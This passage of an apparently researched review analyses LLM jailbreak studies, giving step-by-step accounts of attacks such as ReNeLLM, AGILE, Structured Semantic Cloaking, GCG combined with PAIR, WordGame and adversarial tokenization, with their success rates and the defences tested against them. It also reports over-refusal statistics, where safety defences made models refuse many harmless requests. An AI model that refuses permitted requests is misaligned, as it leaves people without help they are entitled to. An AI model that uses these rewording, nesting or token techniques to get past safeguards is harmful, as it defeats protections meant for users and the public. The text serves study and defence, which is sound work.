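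Luo and colleagues therefore also needed to check the replies. They mainly measured success by looking for refusal phrases, which can't show whether a reply was useful. Success rates on five models were similar when GPT-5 judged the replies, but its instructions let it count any restricted or harmful content related to the original goal, so a general lecture on the subject might pass. Luo and colleagues warn that rewording can reverse a request's original intent and make the success rate misleading.

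Davis, Emil-Popescu and Jana (2026), in *Did the LLM Answer the Question?*, start from the reply instead. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model reads only the reply and writes the request that its content would answer, ignoring anything the reply merely repeats or refuses.
2. Another query produces five decoys, which resemble the original request but ask for something slightly different.
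3. The model compares the reconstructed request with each decoy and chooses which matches the original, or neither.
4. The attack counts as a success if the reconstruction wins most of the comparisons.

If a model answered a disguised question about folding an aeroplane with a history of aviation, the question reconstructed from its reply would be about history and should not match the original. The method therefore catches drift in the reply as well as in the prompt. Its main weakness is that it tends to miss real successes, since a reply can be harmful without containing enough detail to identify the request. Davis and colleagues accept this because they are more concerned about false successes.

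### The cost to legitimate questions

Luo and colleagues also made a safe counterpart for each of their 50 requests by adding a negation or changing a noun. A request about a bomb, for example, became one about a bomb-shaped cake. They then tested seven defences on nine models. The table gives the average percentage of prompts that the models answered.

| Defence | HILL's harmful prompts | Safe counterparts |
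|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 75% |
| Random character changes (four kinds) | 87–91% | 66–73% |
| Paraphrasing the prompt | 89% | 87% |
| Having a model state the user's intention first | 60% | 64% |
| Telling the model to put safety before helpfulness | 41% | 58% |

Without a defence, the models refused the safe requests more often than the attacks. The safe versions kept many alarming words, while HILL's attacks were polite questions that sounded harmless. Paraphrasing considerably reduced refusals of the safe requests, perhaps because it removed some of those words, but did almost nothing to stop the attacks.

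The measured refusal rate for safe requests may be too high, however, because the study's list of refusal phrases includes "illegal" and "unethical". A helpful answer that began by explaining how to avoid something illegal could count as a refusal.

Luo and colleagues conclude that the last two defences are unreliable because they don't help models recognise harmless intent. Their figures are somewhat more encouraging. Telling models to put safety first reduced answers to the attacks by 50 percentage points and answers to the safe requests by 17, so it did help the models tell the two apart. But with that instruction, they also refused 42% of the safe requests.

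Defences could hinder sincere learners more than these figures indicate, because the safe counterparts are mostly commands with a harmless object rather than students' questions. A student might type exactly the same words as a HILL prompt, and a defence that uses only the prompt would have to treat the two alike. If it halved the attack's success rate, it would also halve the student's chance of an answer. Without other information about the user, the developer can only judge how much harm the answer could do and how many people would have a good reason to want it.

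Models that resist an attack may do so partly by refusing too much. *Involuntary Jailbreak* (2025) reports that o1 and o3 withstood its attack but also frequently rejected clearly harmless questions. Over-refusal may also partly explain HILL's low success rate on o3, though Luo and colleagues didn't test o3 on safe requests.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense attacks and measured how often it then refused harmless requests. They used 100 harmless requests on the same subjects as the harmful ones, and the original model refused 3% of them. When refusals made up 2% of the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24% and refusals of harmless requests rose to 6%. At 5%, no attacks succeeded, but the model refused 22% of the harmless requests. At 30%, it refused 61%.

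## How have scenario generation and rephrasing been combined?

Most combined attacks reword a request and then place it in a scenario. ReNeLLM did this in 2023 by trying random combinations. AGILE, from 2025, adds small word edits guided by an open model's hidden states, and Structured Semantic Cloaking, from March 2026, also breaks the request into pieces. Each beat most earlier attacks in its own tests. When researchers removed one part at a time, they found that rewording usually matters a great deal. The scenario is essential on some models but slightly reduces the attack's success on others, and AGILE's word edits seem to add little.

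### How ReNeLLM rewords and nests a request

Ding, Kuang and colleagues (2023), in *A Wolf in Sheep's Clothing*, built ReNeLLM as a loop:

1. A language model applies between one and six rewriting operations to the request, in random order. One of them, for example, shortens it.
2. A judge model checks that the new wording still looks harmful. If it doesn't, the loop starts again from the original request.
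3. The program places the new wording in one of three task scenarios, chosen at random.
4. The target model answers, and the judge decides whether the answer is harmful. If it isn't, the loop starts again.

A request for help folding a paper aeroplane might become "make paper glider" and appear in a half-finished craft worksheet that the model has to complete. All three scenarios leave something blank and are kinds of task that models are trained on. They therefore create the conflict that Wei and colleagues call competing objectives, because refusing would leave a routine task unfinished.

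The check in step 2 guards against semantic drift, but it also discards rewordings that keep the original purpose but hide it well, which are the ones an attacker most wants.

Ding and colleagues tested ReNeLLM on 520 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. A single prompt per request succeeded 51.2% to 90.0% of the time, depending on the model. With six prompts per request, at least one succeeded for 95.8% to 99.8% of requests across all five models. On Llama 2, ReNeLLM took 132 seconds per request, compared with 565 for GCG and 956 for AutoDAN.

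### Does ReNeLLM need both parts?

The researchers also tried the parts separately. The table gives success rates for one rewriting operation, one scenario, and the two together.

| Prompt | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Claude 2 | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request alone | 1.9% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Rewriting only | 0.4% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Scenario only | 95.4% | 14.8% | 11.4% | 0.6% | 1.4% |
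| Scenario and rewriting | 90.2% | 37.5% | 26.9% | 22.7% | 19.6% |
| Full ReNeLLM | 86.9% | 58.9% | 69.6% | 51.2% | 62.8% |

On Llama-2-7B, the scenario and the rewording were each almost useless alone, but together they succeeded on more than a fifth of the requests. This is the clearest evidence that the two can reinforce each other. On GPT-3.5, however, the scenario was enough by itself, and adding rewording made the attack slightly less effective.

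The last row is harder to interpret because full ReNeLLM chooses among many combinations and keeps searching, while the methods in the other rows each apply a fixed change. Some of ReNeLLM's advantage probably comes from the search.

GPT-4 could often recognise the attacks that it answered. When Ding and colleagues used it to filter ReNeLLM's prompts, the attacks' success fell by 89.4%, compared with only 17.7% when they used GPT-3.5. The GPT-4 result fits later evidence that a model can represent a request as harmful and still comply.

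Ding and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-2-13B to resist attacks that used one of the three scenarios. As mismatched generalisation predicts, the attack success rate fell from 100% to zero in a similar scenario but was still 88.1% in the third, which looked less like the training examples.

Later attacks also depend heavily on rewording. In *Jailbreaking LLMs via Semantically Relevant Nested Scenarios with Targeted Toxic Knowledge* (2025), a generated scenario that contained the request in its original wording succeeded only 4% to 10% of the time on six models.

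*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested an attack called ReCode, which rewords a request, makes small random changes to its characters and nests it in a task. With up to 20 calls to the target per request, its success rate averaged 81.0% across five models. The average fell to 27.2% without rewording and to 65.0% without nesting. The comparison exaggerates the value of rewording, because the version without it had only five fixed prompts to try, but a difference of 54 percentage points is too large to dismiss.

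ReCode also omits ReNeLLM's check that the new wording looks harmful. When He and colleagues restored it, average success fell from 81.0% to 77.6%, and the average number of calls to the attacker model rose from 7 to 19. Their judge compared each reply with the original request, so skipping the check doesn't seem to have made the prompts drift far from the original requests.

Adding a scenario can even lower the success rate. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, ReCode succeeded on 46% of requests with scenario nesting and 57% without it. He and colleagues suggest that this model is more sensitive to recognisable jailbreak structures. If so, it treats the scenario as a sign of an attack, as GPT-3.5 came to do with well-known jailbreak prompts.

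### How ReNeLLM performs on newer models

Recent estimates of ReNeLLM's success rate vary widely. He and colleagues found that it succeeded against GPT-4o 98.5% of the time on HarmBench's 200 standard requests. Sun, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Semantic Cloaking for Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models*, reported 36.0% for the same attack, model and requests.

The two studies used different judges, but the number of attempts may matter more. He et al. allowed up to 100 calls per request, and ReNeLLM used an average of 3.8. An attack with about a one-in-four chance of success on each call would need about four calls on average. It would fail on most requests if limited to one call, but succeed on almost all of them if allowed 100.

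He and colleagues also tested newer models on JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, with a limit of 20 calls and GPT-4o as the judge. ReNeLLM succeeded on 54% of requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro, 31% to GPT-5 and 21% to Claude Sonnet 4.6. It still works sometimes, but much less reliably than on the models of 2023.

### How AGILE chooses its edits

Wang and colleagues designed AGILE to combine the advantages of prompt-level and token-level attacks. In its first stage, a generator model writes the user's side of a harmless conversation, in an unusual style and on a theme related to the request. The generator then rewords the request to fit the conversation, and the target model supplies its own replies to the earlier turns. For the paper aeroplane, lighthouse keepers might discuss the wind before a long question about how one of them would prepare a sheet of paper for flight.

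Wang and colleagues wanted unusual contexts because safety training is less likely to have covered them. The generator gets no feedback from the target, so an attacker can write one batch of prompts and use it against several models.

The second stage makes small edits to the reworded request. AGILE first finds the tokens that receive the most attention in the open model's first layer and considers synonyms for them. A small classifier reads the model's final hidden state and predicts whether the model is about to refuse, with about 90% accuracy. It produces one score for refusing, R, and another for complying, C. AGILE chooses the synonym that gives the lowest value of:

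L = log[1 + exp(R − C)]

The refusal margin is R − C, the refusal score minus the compliance score. The loss is about 3.05 when the margin is 3, 0.69 when it is 0, and 0.05 when it is −3. Wang and colleagues say they use raw scores instead of probabilities partly to get a smoother gradient, but choosing a synonym doesn't require a gradient. AGILE compares a few candidates, and with this formula it always picks the one with the lowest margin.

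AGILE then inserts a few tokens in places that receive little attention. A second classifier, which distinguishes harmful from harmless conversations with 99% accuracy, guides the choice of tokens. At both steps, AGILE rejects any edit that moves the prompt's embedding too far from that of the starting text.

AGILE therefore searches for text that puts the model in a hidden state associated with compliance, whereas GCG searches for text that makes the model's reply open agreeably. Both methods need access to a model's internals, but AGILE's finished prompt is plain text, so an attacker can prepare it on an open model and send it to a closed one.

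### AGILE's results on open models

Wang and colleagues tested AGILE on six open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, using HarmBench's 200 standard requests. The last two columns of the table show the results with a part of the first stage removed.

| Target | AutoDAN | ReNeLLM | AGILE | AGILE without the conversation | AGILE without rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 68.5% | 43.5% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 55.0% |
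| Llama-3.1-8B | 75.0% | 59.0% | 68.5% | 68.5% | 42.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 58.5% | 31.5% | 72.5% | 78.0% | 45.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 77.0% | 53.5% | 89.0% | 80.0% | 80.5% |
| GLM-4-9B | 73.0% | 62.5% | 76.0% | 82.0% | 75.0% |
| Phi-4-Mini | 53.0% | 21.5% | 73.0% | 71.0% | 45.0% |

The full method beat every earlier attack on five of the six models, but AutoDAN did better on Llama-3.1-8B. The paper reports a gain of up to 37.74% over the strongest rival. This is the relative gain on Phi-4-Mini, where the rate rose 20 percentage points, from 53.0% to 73.0%.

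AGILE had 25 prompts for each request, and it succeeded if any of them got the judge's highest harmfulness score. Figures in the paper's appendix imply that individual prompts succeeded between about 10% and 28% of the time, depending on the model. On Llama-3-8B, the success rate was 13.5% per prompt and 76.0% per request. Most of the benefit came from the first 15 prompts.

The other attacks had different limits, so the comparison isn't fully controlled. ReNeLLM could run for up to 20 rounds, and GCG had 100 steps, a fifth of the number in its original experiments.

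AGILE also used an uncensored model to reword harmful requests, because Llama-3-8B often refused. The researchers kept Llama-3-8B as the attacker for the rival methods, where they saw no refusals. Even so, a safety-trained model can be a weaker attacker, as GPT-3.5 seemed to be in PAIR. This difference could account for some of the lead over rival methods, especially because rewording turned out to be AGILE's most important part.

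### Which parts of AGILE matter?

The first stage produced most of AGILE's success, and the token edits added smaller gains. Within the first stage, rewording mattered far more than the conversation. The full method's success rate averaged 75.8% across the six models. Removing the rewording lowered the average to about 57%, while removing the conversation left it almost unchanged at 75.9%.

Individual models differed from these averages. Removing the rewording caused a drop of at least 21 points on four models but only one point on GLM-4-9B. On Qwen2.5-7B, removing either part caused a drop of about nine points.

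Wang and colleagues argue that the conversation still matters even if the target never sees it, because it helps the generator write a well-disguised request. But they also say that, in their timing tests, the version without the conversation generates none. If they ran the ablation the same way, the conversation contributed almost nothing on average. If they instead generated a conversation and hid it from the target, it may still have influenced the style of the question.

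*Response Attack* (2025) gives context a larger role by planting a mildly harmful earlier reply in the conversation. Removing that reply and its follow-up prompt lowered success on Gemini 2.5 from 83.5% to 52.5%. Averaged across models, the attack succeeded 48.5% of the time without this context and 57.2% in one version without rewording. The paper calls context the main driver, but the gap between these averages is modest, and the context test removed both the reply and the follow-up prompt. AGILE's conversations are harmless, which may explain why they have so little effect.

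The evidence for AGILE's token-level stage is weaker. Using attention to choose which positions to edit, instead of choosing them at random, raised the success rate by 6.5 points on Llama-3.2-3B, 4.5 on Phi-4-Mini, 3.5 on Llama-3-8B and 1.5 on both Qwen2.5-7B and GLM-4-9B. It made no difference on Llama-3.1-8B.

Most of these gains are too small to be convincing. Each result comes from one run, and AGILE samples its inserted tokens at random. The paper's figures for a direct attack also differ between comparisons, with 89.0% and 85.5% on Qwen2.5-7B and 72.5% and 70.0% on Llama-3.2-3B. These differences are about as large as the average gain from attention, 2.9 points.

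The test also doesn't answer the main question about hidden states, which is whether reading them helps or whether almost any small variation would work as well. AGILE uses attention to choose where to edit and classifiers to choose which words to use, and the classifiers guided the edits in both conditions. A better control would choose synonyms and extra tokens at random.

AGILE does combine prompt-level and token-level techniques in its design. In practice, it seems to be mainly a rewording attack with some token-level refinement.

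### Transfer to other models

Wang and colleagues optimised prompts on Llama-3-8B, then tried them unchanged on other models. The table includes ActorBreaker, an attack that leads up to a request over several turns.

| Target | AGILE | ReNeLLM | AutoDAN | ActorBreaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 57.5% | 6.0% | 21.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.0% | 11.5% | 0.0% | 21.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 57.5% | 63.0% | 2.5% | 19.5% |
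| DeepSeek-V3 | 73.0% | 58.0% | 18.5% | 27.5% |

AGILE and ReNeLLM transferred far better than AutoDAN, although AutoDAN worked well on the open models. GCG's suffixes transferred even worse, with success rates of 2.5% on GPT-4o and zero on Claude and Gemini. AGILE clearly outperformed ReNeLLM only on DeepSeek-V3. Claude resisted all the attacks fairly well.

AGILE transferred to eight other open models better than every competing method, by at least 12 percentage points. On five of the smaller models, prompts made for Llama-3-8B worked nearly as well as prompts made for each model itself. They did equally well on Llama-3.1-8B and at most eight points worse on the others.

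This transferability helps an attacker who can't inspect the target, but it also gives reason to doubt that the token edits matter much. If success depended on fitting a prompt to one model's hidden states, the prompt should lose more of its effectiveness on another model. Different models may represent refusal in similar ways, which would let such edits transfer. But the ablations point to a simpler explanation, that the rewording accounts for most of the success and isn't specific to any model.

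### How long AGILE takes

Wang and colleagues describe the version of AGILE without a conversation as nearly twice as fast as AutoDAN and ReNeLLM, but they count only the editing stage. That stage took 4.7 hours on one graphics processor, against 7.5 hours for AutoDAN and 8.2 for ReNeLLM. Including classifier training and prompt generation, AGILE took 8.4 hours. The full version took 26 hours because the model had to process the whole conversation each time it evaluated an edit.

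Excluding the preparation makes sense if an attacker plans to reuse it. The generated prompts can be used on many targets, although each new open model needs its own classifiers. For a single set of requests and one model, AGILE without the conversation was slightly slower than either rival. Since removing the conversation barely affected success, the full version offers little advantage.

### Compliant replies that miss the request

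AGILE often avoided a refusal without getting what the attacker wanted. In all six categories of HarmBench request, the non-refusal rate was generally above 60%, but only 10% to 28% of individual prompts fully succeeded. The non-refusal rate depends on matching the openings of replies, so it may miss some refusals, but the gap is large.

Success rates were lowest for requests about harassment and misinformation, where individual prompts almost always succeeded less than 10% of the time. For cybercrime, at least one of the 25 prompts worked on 97.5% of requests to Llama-3-8B and on every request to the other five models.

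Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to vagueness. They had GPT-4o separate the reworded requests that asked for specific methods from the vague ones, which asked for opinions, stories or general ideas. On Llama-3-8B, about two-thirds were vague. The specific requests succeeded 22.2% of the time and the vague ones 9.6%, and most of the other models showed a similar gap.

More editing can make the problem worse. In one example, the model gave practical instructions for theft when the prompt was edited at five positions, but a whimsical story with little usable information when it was edited at nine. Each edit had to pass the embedding check, so changes that seemed acceptable separately must have altered the request when combined.

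### AGILE and ReNeLLM against defences

The researchers tested three defences against prompts optimised on Llama-3-8B: a perplexity filter, Llama Guard to screen the prompts, and SafeDecoding, which makes safer continuations more likely as the model writes its reply.

| Target | No defence | Perplexity filter | Llama Guard | SafeDecoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 76.0% | 73.0% | 59.0% | 35.5% |
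| Llama-2-7B | 77.0% | 74.0% | 60.0% | 60.0% |

The perplexity filter had almost no effect, because AGILE's prompts are mostly ordinary language. Ding and colleagues also tested a perplexity filter on 368 ReNeLLM prompts that had worked on every model, and it reduced the success rate only to 95.9%. A defence that deletes random tokens lowered it to between 72% and 76%.

SafeDecoding more than halved AGILE's success rate on Llama-3-8B, but it was much less effective on Llama-2-7B, where it did no better than Llama Guard. Wang and colleagues suggest that SafeDecoding counteracts the hidden-state edits, but they don't test it on prompts without those edits. Because it acts on the reply, it might work equally well against the reworded request alone.

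Instructions in the system prompt can also defend against these attacks. When Ding and colleagues told models to put safety before helpfulness, ReNeLLM's success rate fell to 4.9% on GPT-4 and zero on Claude 2, but only to 82.1% on GPT-3.5. Adding a reminder to examine the request first lowered the rate on GPT-3.5 to 3.3%. They don't report how often the models then refused harmless requests, but a similar instruction caused many such refusals in the tests of HILL.

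### Breaking the request into pieces

Structured Semantic Cloaking (S2C) fragments a request as well as reframing it. It presents the request as part of an important task, moves key words to another part of the prompt, and disguises them, leaving clues that let the model recover them. Sun and colleagues argue that safeguards are less likely to respond when a model has to piece the meaning together as it works.

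They tested this idea before building the full attack. For 100 harmful requests, they compared how probable a refusal and an agreeable reply were at the start of the response:

D = log p(refusal opening) − log p(agreeable opening)

Like AGILE's margin, D measures a model's early preference for refusing, but it uses the model's output instead of a hidden state. D was consistently lower for fragmented requests than for the originals. However, the paper's example of a fragmented prompt also tells the model to begin agreeably. If the original prompts lacked that instruction, the instruction could explain part of the difference.

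On the JailbreakBench requests, S2C had an average success rate of 89.4% across 16 models. CodeChameleon, an earlier attack that encrypts requests, averaged 79.7%, PAIR 52.8% and ReNeLLM 43.1%. S2C's largest advantage was on OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B, where it reached 82% and the next-best attack reached 45%. On GPT-5-mini, S2C reached 50% and PAIR 24%. On Claude Haiku 4.5, however, CodeChameleon did better than S2C, with 76% against 63%.

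A single judge model scored all these results, and the paper gives no confidence intervals. S2C also draws on a pool of disguises, few of which worked well when the researchers used them separately. Choosing one at random for each request should give roughly the average of their separate success rates. S2C's overall rate is higher, which suggests that requests got more than one try.

S2C, like ReNeLLM, needed context on some models but not on others. Without reframing, its success rate fell from 52% to 12% on GPT-5-mini and from 86% to 71% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It hardly changed on DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS-20B, and rose from 95% to 100% on Qwen3-32B. The paper has no comparable test of the full attack without fragmentation, so it remains unclear how much fragmentation contributes to the final success rate.

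Another experiment casts doubt on the proposed explanation that the attack works by keeping the harmful meaning from appearing in one piece. Sun and colleagues told the models to write out the recovered request before answering it, which should have restored many refusals if the explanation were right. The attack's success rate did fall from 86% to 51% on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and from 94% to 79% on Llama-3.3-70B, but it stayed about the same or rose on the other nine models.

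Stronger disguises didn't reliably help, partly because the model has to understand the request to answer it. Combining two disguises made little difference to success on most models. Phi-4 was especially bad at recovering hidden words, so it probably failed to comply with some requests because it misunderstood them. In one case, it misread the clues in a disguised request for a social media campaign ridiculing people for their weight, and wrote a campaign encouraging elderly and disabled people to take up gardening.

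## Does joining token search to prompt writing beat either alone?

Combining them can work better than either alone, but the gain depends on the model, and few experiments show which part produced it. In the most direct test, *Advancing Jailbreak Strategies* (Ahmed, Kandula and colleagues, Purdue University, 2025) added GCG's token search to two prompt-level attacks, PAIR and a word-guessing game. This raised PAIR's success rate sharply on Llama-3 but not clearly on Llama-2, and made almost no difference to the word-guessing game. Other studies suggest that a combination works best when both parts push the model towards the same reply, and that the weaker part can sometimes make the stronger one less effective.

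### GCG with PAIR

Ahmed and colleagues wanted each method to make up for the other's weakness. They expected PAIR to reduce the number of queries and GCG to limit PAIR's semantic drift, because the response opening that GCG targets restates the request.

Each round of the combined attack has four steps:

1. GCG computes a token-level addition.
2. An attacker model, Vicuna-7B, writes a new prompt using the record of earlier attempts.
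3. The program joins the two and sends them to the target.
4. Llama Guard judges the reply. If the attempt failed, the exchange goes into the record for the next round.

Five searches ran in parallel for up to ten rounds each, which allowed 50 attempts per request.

For the token-level part of the attack, the researchers optimised only one token to save time, whereas GCG normally optimises about 20. Generating a whole attack took 18 to 20 seconds. They justify using one token with evidence that longer suffixes stop helping beyond a certain length. That evidence supports avoiding very long suffixes, but it also shows success rising with length at first, so optimising a single token should be a weak form of GCG.

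Two models, Llama Guard and a version of Mistral from *SORRY-Bench* (2024), judged the final results. *SORRY-Bench* is a benchmark of refusals that used more than 7,000 human judgements to design an automatic judge.

| Attack | Mistral judge: Vicuna-7B | Mistral judge: Llama-2-7B | Mistral judge: Llama-3 | Llama Guard: Vicuna-7B | Llama Guard: Llama-2-7B | Llama Guard: Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
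| PAIR | 75.8% | 31.4% | 58.4% | 44.0% | 9.4% | 23.0% |
| GCG with PAIR | 87.4% | 24.2% | 91.6% | 78.0% | 24.0% | 79.0% |
| Word game | 83.2% | 56.6% | 82.0% | 66.0% | 37.8% | 39.6% |
| GCG with word game | 84.0% | 56.8% | 80.4% | 65.7% | 37.4% | 39.1% |

On Llama-3, the combination beat PAIR by 33 points under one judge and 56 under the other. On Llama-2, it showed an improvement under only one of the two judges.

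Llama Guard's figures favour the combined attack because Llama Guard also determined when each search stopped. This may be why its figures differ from the Mistral judge's by 22 to 35 points on PAIR but by no more than 13 on the combination. The Mistral judge was not used in the search, so its figures are the better evidence.

Even under that judge, the comparison with PAIR is uneven. The PAIR baseline reused prompts from another research team, while the combined attack could make up to 50 new attempts. An attack that works on 5% of attempts would succeed on about 92% of requests given 50 independent tries. Real attempts aren't independent, but the extra tries could still account for much of the gain on Llama-3. A fair test would give PAIR the same 50 attempts without the added token.

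### The missing comparison with GCG

The paper's abstract says that combining GCG with PAIR consistently beat either attack alone. The results can't support this claim because they include no test of GCG alone.

The reused PAIR prompts came from *JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, 2025), which studied a defence and also tested GCG. Ahmed and colleagues probably used the same requests as *JBShield*. They describe theirs as 850 requests from SORRY-Bench, but *SORRY-Bench* has 440 basic requests, while the JBShield set has 850, drawn from AdvBench and HEx-PHI. Both studies also used a SORRY-Bench judge. The JBShield figures for undefended models can therefore serve as a rough substitute for the missing tests.

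| Target | GCG alone, JBShield study | PAIR alone, JBShield study | GCG with PAIR, Purdue study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 86% | 88% | 87.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 50% | 30% | 24.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 64% | 30% | 91.6% |

The combination did no better than either part on Vicuna and much worse than full GCG on Llama-2, perhaps because one token works less well than a full suffix. It beat both only on Llama-3. The JBShield figures come from 50 prompts per attack, so they could easily be off by ten percentage points. The setup also matters a lot, since PAIR's success rate on Llama-3 was 30% in one study and 58.4% in the other.

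### Why the word game conflicts with GCG

The second pairing uses an attack from *WordGame* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2024), which replaces the most revealing word in a request with a blank and gives clues to it. A question about folding a paper aeroplane might leave out "aeroplane" and mention wings and a runway. The model solves the puzzle, then answers the question.

The puzzle hides the revealing word and is also meant to change how the reply begins. Safety training teaches a model to prefer a refusal to a harmful answer. If the prompt asks the model to work through clues first, neither a refusal nor a harmful answer is a natural way to begin, so the training gives less guidance. A stronger version adds unrelated quiz questions before the request.

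This conflicts with GCG's target opening, because a model playing the game begins with the clues. Ahmed and colleagues tried to reconcile the two by removing the quiz questions and telling the models to solve the puzzle silently, but the models almost always reasoned about the clues aloud anyway. GCG was therefore optimizing for an opening that the rest of the prompt made less likely.

Adding GCG changed the word game's success rate by less than two percentage points in all six comparisons, and slightly lowered it in four, so the word game accounted for nearly all of the success. Under the Mistral judge, the combination succeeded more than 80% of the time on Vicuna and Llama-3 but 56.8% of the time on Llama-2, so the abstract's claim of a rate above 80% doesn't hold for all three models. The Mistral judge also counted more replies as successful jailbreaks than the other judge did, although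 the abstract calls it "stricter".

### The two defences

Across three models, the two combinations got past the defences JBShield and Gradient Cuff in three of 12 cases, all on Vicuna-7B. GCG with PAIR succeeded 37% of the time against JBShield and 58% against Gradient Cuff. GCG with the word game succeeded 57% of the time against Gradient Cuff but never against JBShield. On Llama-2 and Llama-3, both defences blocked every attack. The abstract, however, says that the defences fully blocked the single attacks but that both combinations "reliably pierced" them.

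The JBShield defence uses two directions in the model's hidden states. One separates harmful prompts from harmless ones, and the other separates jailbreaks from plain harmful requests. If a prompt scores highly on both, JBShield strengthens the first signal and weakens the second, which makes the model more likely to refuse.

In the *JBShield* paper's own tests on Vicuna, the single attacks sometimes got past the defence: GCG succeeded 18% of the time and PAIR 4%. Ahmed and colleagues give PAIR's rate as 0.04%, but even one success in 850 requests would be 0.12%. They probably copied the fraction 0.04 and added a percent sign. The combined attack's 37% success rate is still about twice GCG's. However, JBShield normally learns each kind of attack from 30 examples, and Ahmed and colleagues used its existing settings. Giving it 30 examples of the combined attack might have improved its defence.

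Gradient Cuff comes from Hu, Chen and Ho (2024), in *Gradient Cuff*. It first has the model answer the prompt ten times and calculates:

refusal loss = 1 − (refusals ÷ replies)

Gradient Cuff rejects a prompt if the loss is below 0.5, meaning that more than half the replies were refusals. Otherwise, it shifts the prompt's internal representation slightly in ten random directions and measures how sharply the loss changes. The loss tends to change more sharply for harmful prompts, so it also rejects prompts for which the change exceeds a threshold. The researchers set this threshold to reject about 5% of harmless prompts. Ahmed and colleagues say they ran the official code, but at one point they wrongly describe Gradient Cuff as a change to the model's training.

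Hu and colleagues found that Gradient Cuff refused 89.2% of GCG prompts and 69.4% of PAIR prompts on Vicuna. When they adapted PAIR to this defence, the share of its prompts that avoided refusal rose from 30.6% to 64.4%. An attacker evidently didn't need a token search to get past Gradient Cuff on Vicuna. These figures measure refusals, while the Purdue figures measure replies judged harmful, so the two aren't directly comparable.

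Vicuna was the exception partly because it refuses less often, which weakens a defence like Gradient Cuff that counts a model's refusals. Averaged over six kinds of attack, Gradient Cuff's first step alone refused 69.8% of prompts on Llama-2 but only 29.6% on Vicuna.

Ahmed and colleagues suggest that the word game with the added token got past Gradient Cuff because the model starts by playing the game, which keeps early signs of refusal low. But the model also starts that way in the plain word game, which they report Gradient Cuff blocked completely. The paper doesn't show how the added token might have made the difference.

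### EnJa

*EnJa* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024), an earlier combination, avoids the word game's conflict. An attacker model disguises the request, and a check discards disguises that have drifted off topic. A fixed passage of readable instructions, called the connector, then joins the disguised request to a GCG suffix. The token search for the suffix targets an opening taken from a sample reply to the disguised request, so the prompt and the suffix both push the model towards the same reply.

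EnJa also changes GCG itself. In the later stages of the search, it adds a penalty for replies that begin agreeably and then refuse:

total loss = GCG's loss + 0.2 × average probability of the refusal tokens

It also searches for two suffixes at once and starts from one that worked earlier. The researchers tested the attack on 50 AdvBench requests.

| Target | GCG | PAIR | EnJa |
|---|---|---|---|
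| Vicuna-7B | 86% | 97% | 98% |
| Vicuna-13B | 88% | 95% | 98% |
| Llama-2-7B | 64% | 27% | 94% |
| Llama-2-13B | 38% | 13% | 88% |

On the Vicuna models, PAIR was already close to the maximum. On the Llama-2 models, EnJa beat the better of these two attacks by 30 and 50 points. The PAIR figures come from another benchmark, but the gaps are so large that this probably doesn't explain all of them.

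The source of the gains is less clear. Removing the connector lowered EnJa's success rate on Llama-2-7B from 94% to 44%, below the 64% for GCG alone on the plain request, so joining a disguised request to a suffix was apparently not enough. The connector, which mattered most in these tests, is ordinary text and involves no token search. The researchers didn't test EnJa without its suffix, so we can't tell how much the suffix adds.

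In *TROPT*, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) make a similar complaint about token-search research in general. New methods often come with other improvements, such as a different objective, and researchers test them under different conditions, so it is hard to tell how good the search itself is.

EnJa's transfer results partly separate the effect of the prompts from that of the suffixes. The researchers made both using Llama-2-7B and tried every pairing on GPT-4. Five disguised prompts with one suffix succeeded on 34% of requests. Adding a second suffix raised this to 36%, while using ten prompts with one suffix raised it to 44%. Ten prompts with two suffixes reached 56%, so the second suffix helped more when there were more prompts to pair it with. The test used only 50 requests, so a difference of two points is a single request.

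### Changing how the text is split

Adversarial tokenization changes how a request is divided into tokens without changing its letters. A model's software always divides a given text the same way, but other divisions are possible. Llama 3 normally reads "penguin" as "p" and "enguin", though "peng" and "uin" would spell the same word. Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, found that models still understand text divided in unusual ways but are less likely to refuse it. They suggest that pre-training teaches a model the meaning of many divisions, while the much smaller amount of safety training covers mainly the standard one, which is another case of mismatched generalisation.

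Their attack repeatedly makes small changes to the division and keeps the version that makes an agreeable opening most likely. They also combined it with AutoDAN, the genetic algorithm. The table gives average scores on AdvBench, not success rates. Scores range from 0 to 1, and a higher score means a more relevant and useful answer to the harmful request.

| Target | Tokenization alone | AutoDAN alone | Both |
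|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 | 0.214 | 0.239 | 0.670 |
| Gemma 2 | 0.150 | 0.429 | 0.390 |
| Llama 3 | 0.275 | 0.060 | 0.099 |

On OLMo 2, the combination of AutoDAN and the new tokenization scored higher than their separate scores added together. This is the clearest sign in any of these studies that token-level and prompt-level changes can reinforce each other. On Gemma 2, the success came from AutoDAN, and adding the new tokenization slightly lowered its score. On Llama 3, adding AutoDAN removed most of the tokenization's benefit.

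Geh and colleagues suggest that Llama 3's safety training included known jailbreak techniques. If so, AutoDAN's text may have triggered a refusal of a request the model would otherwise have answered, much as adding a scenario seemed to make ReCode less effective on Claude Sonnet 4.6. They also reused the token divisions they had found for the plain request, and searching again with AutoDAN's text in place might have worked better.

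The attacker must control the tokens directly. A service that accepts only text prevents the attack by splitting the text into tokens in the standard way, but this doesn't protect open models that people run themselves.

### Changing what a word means

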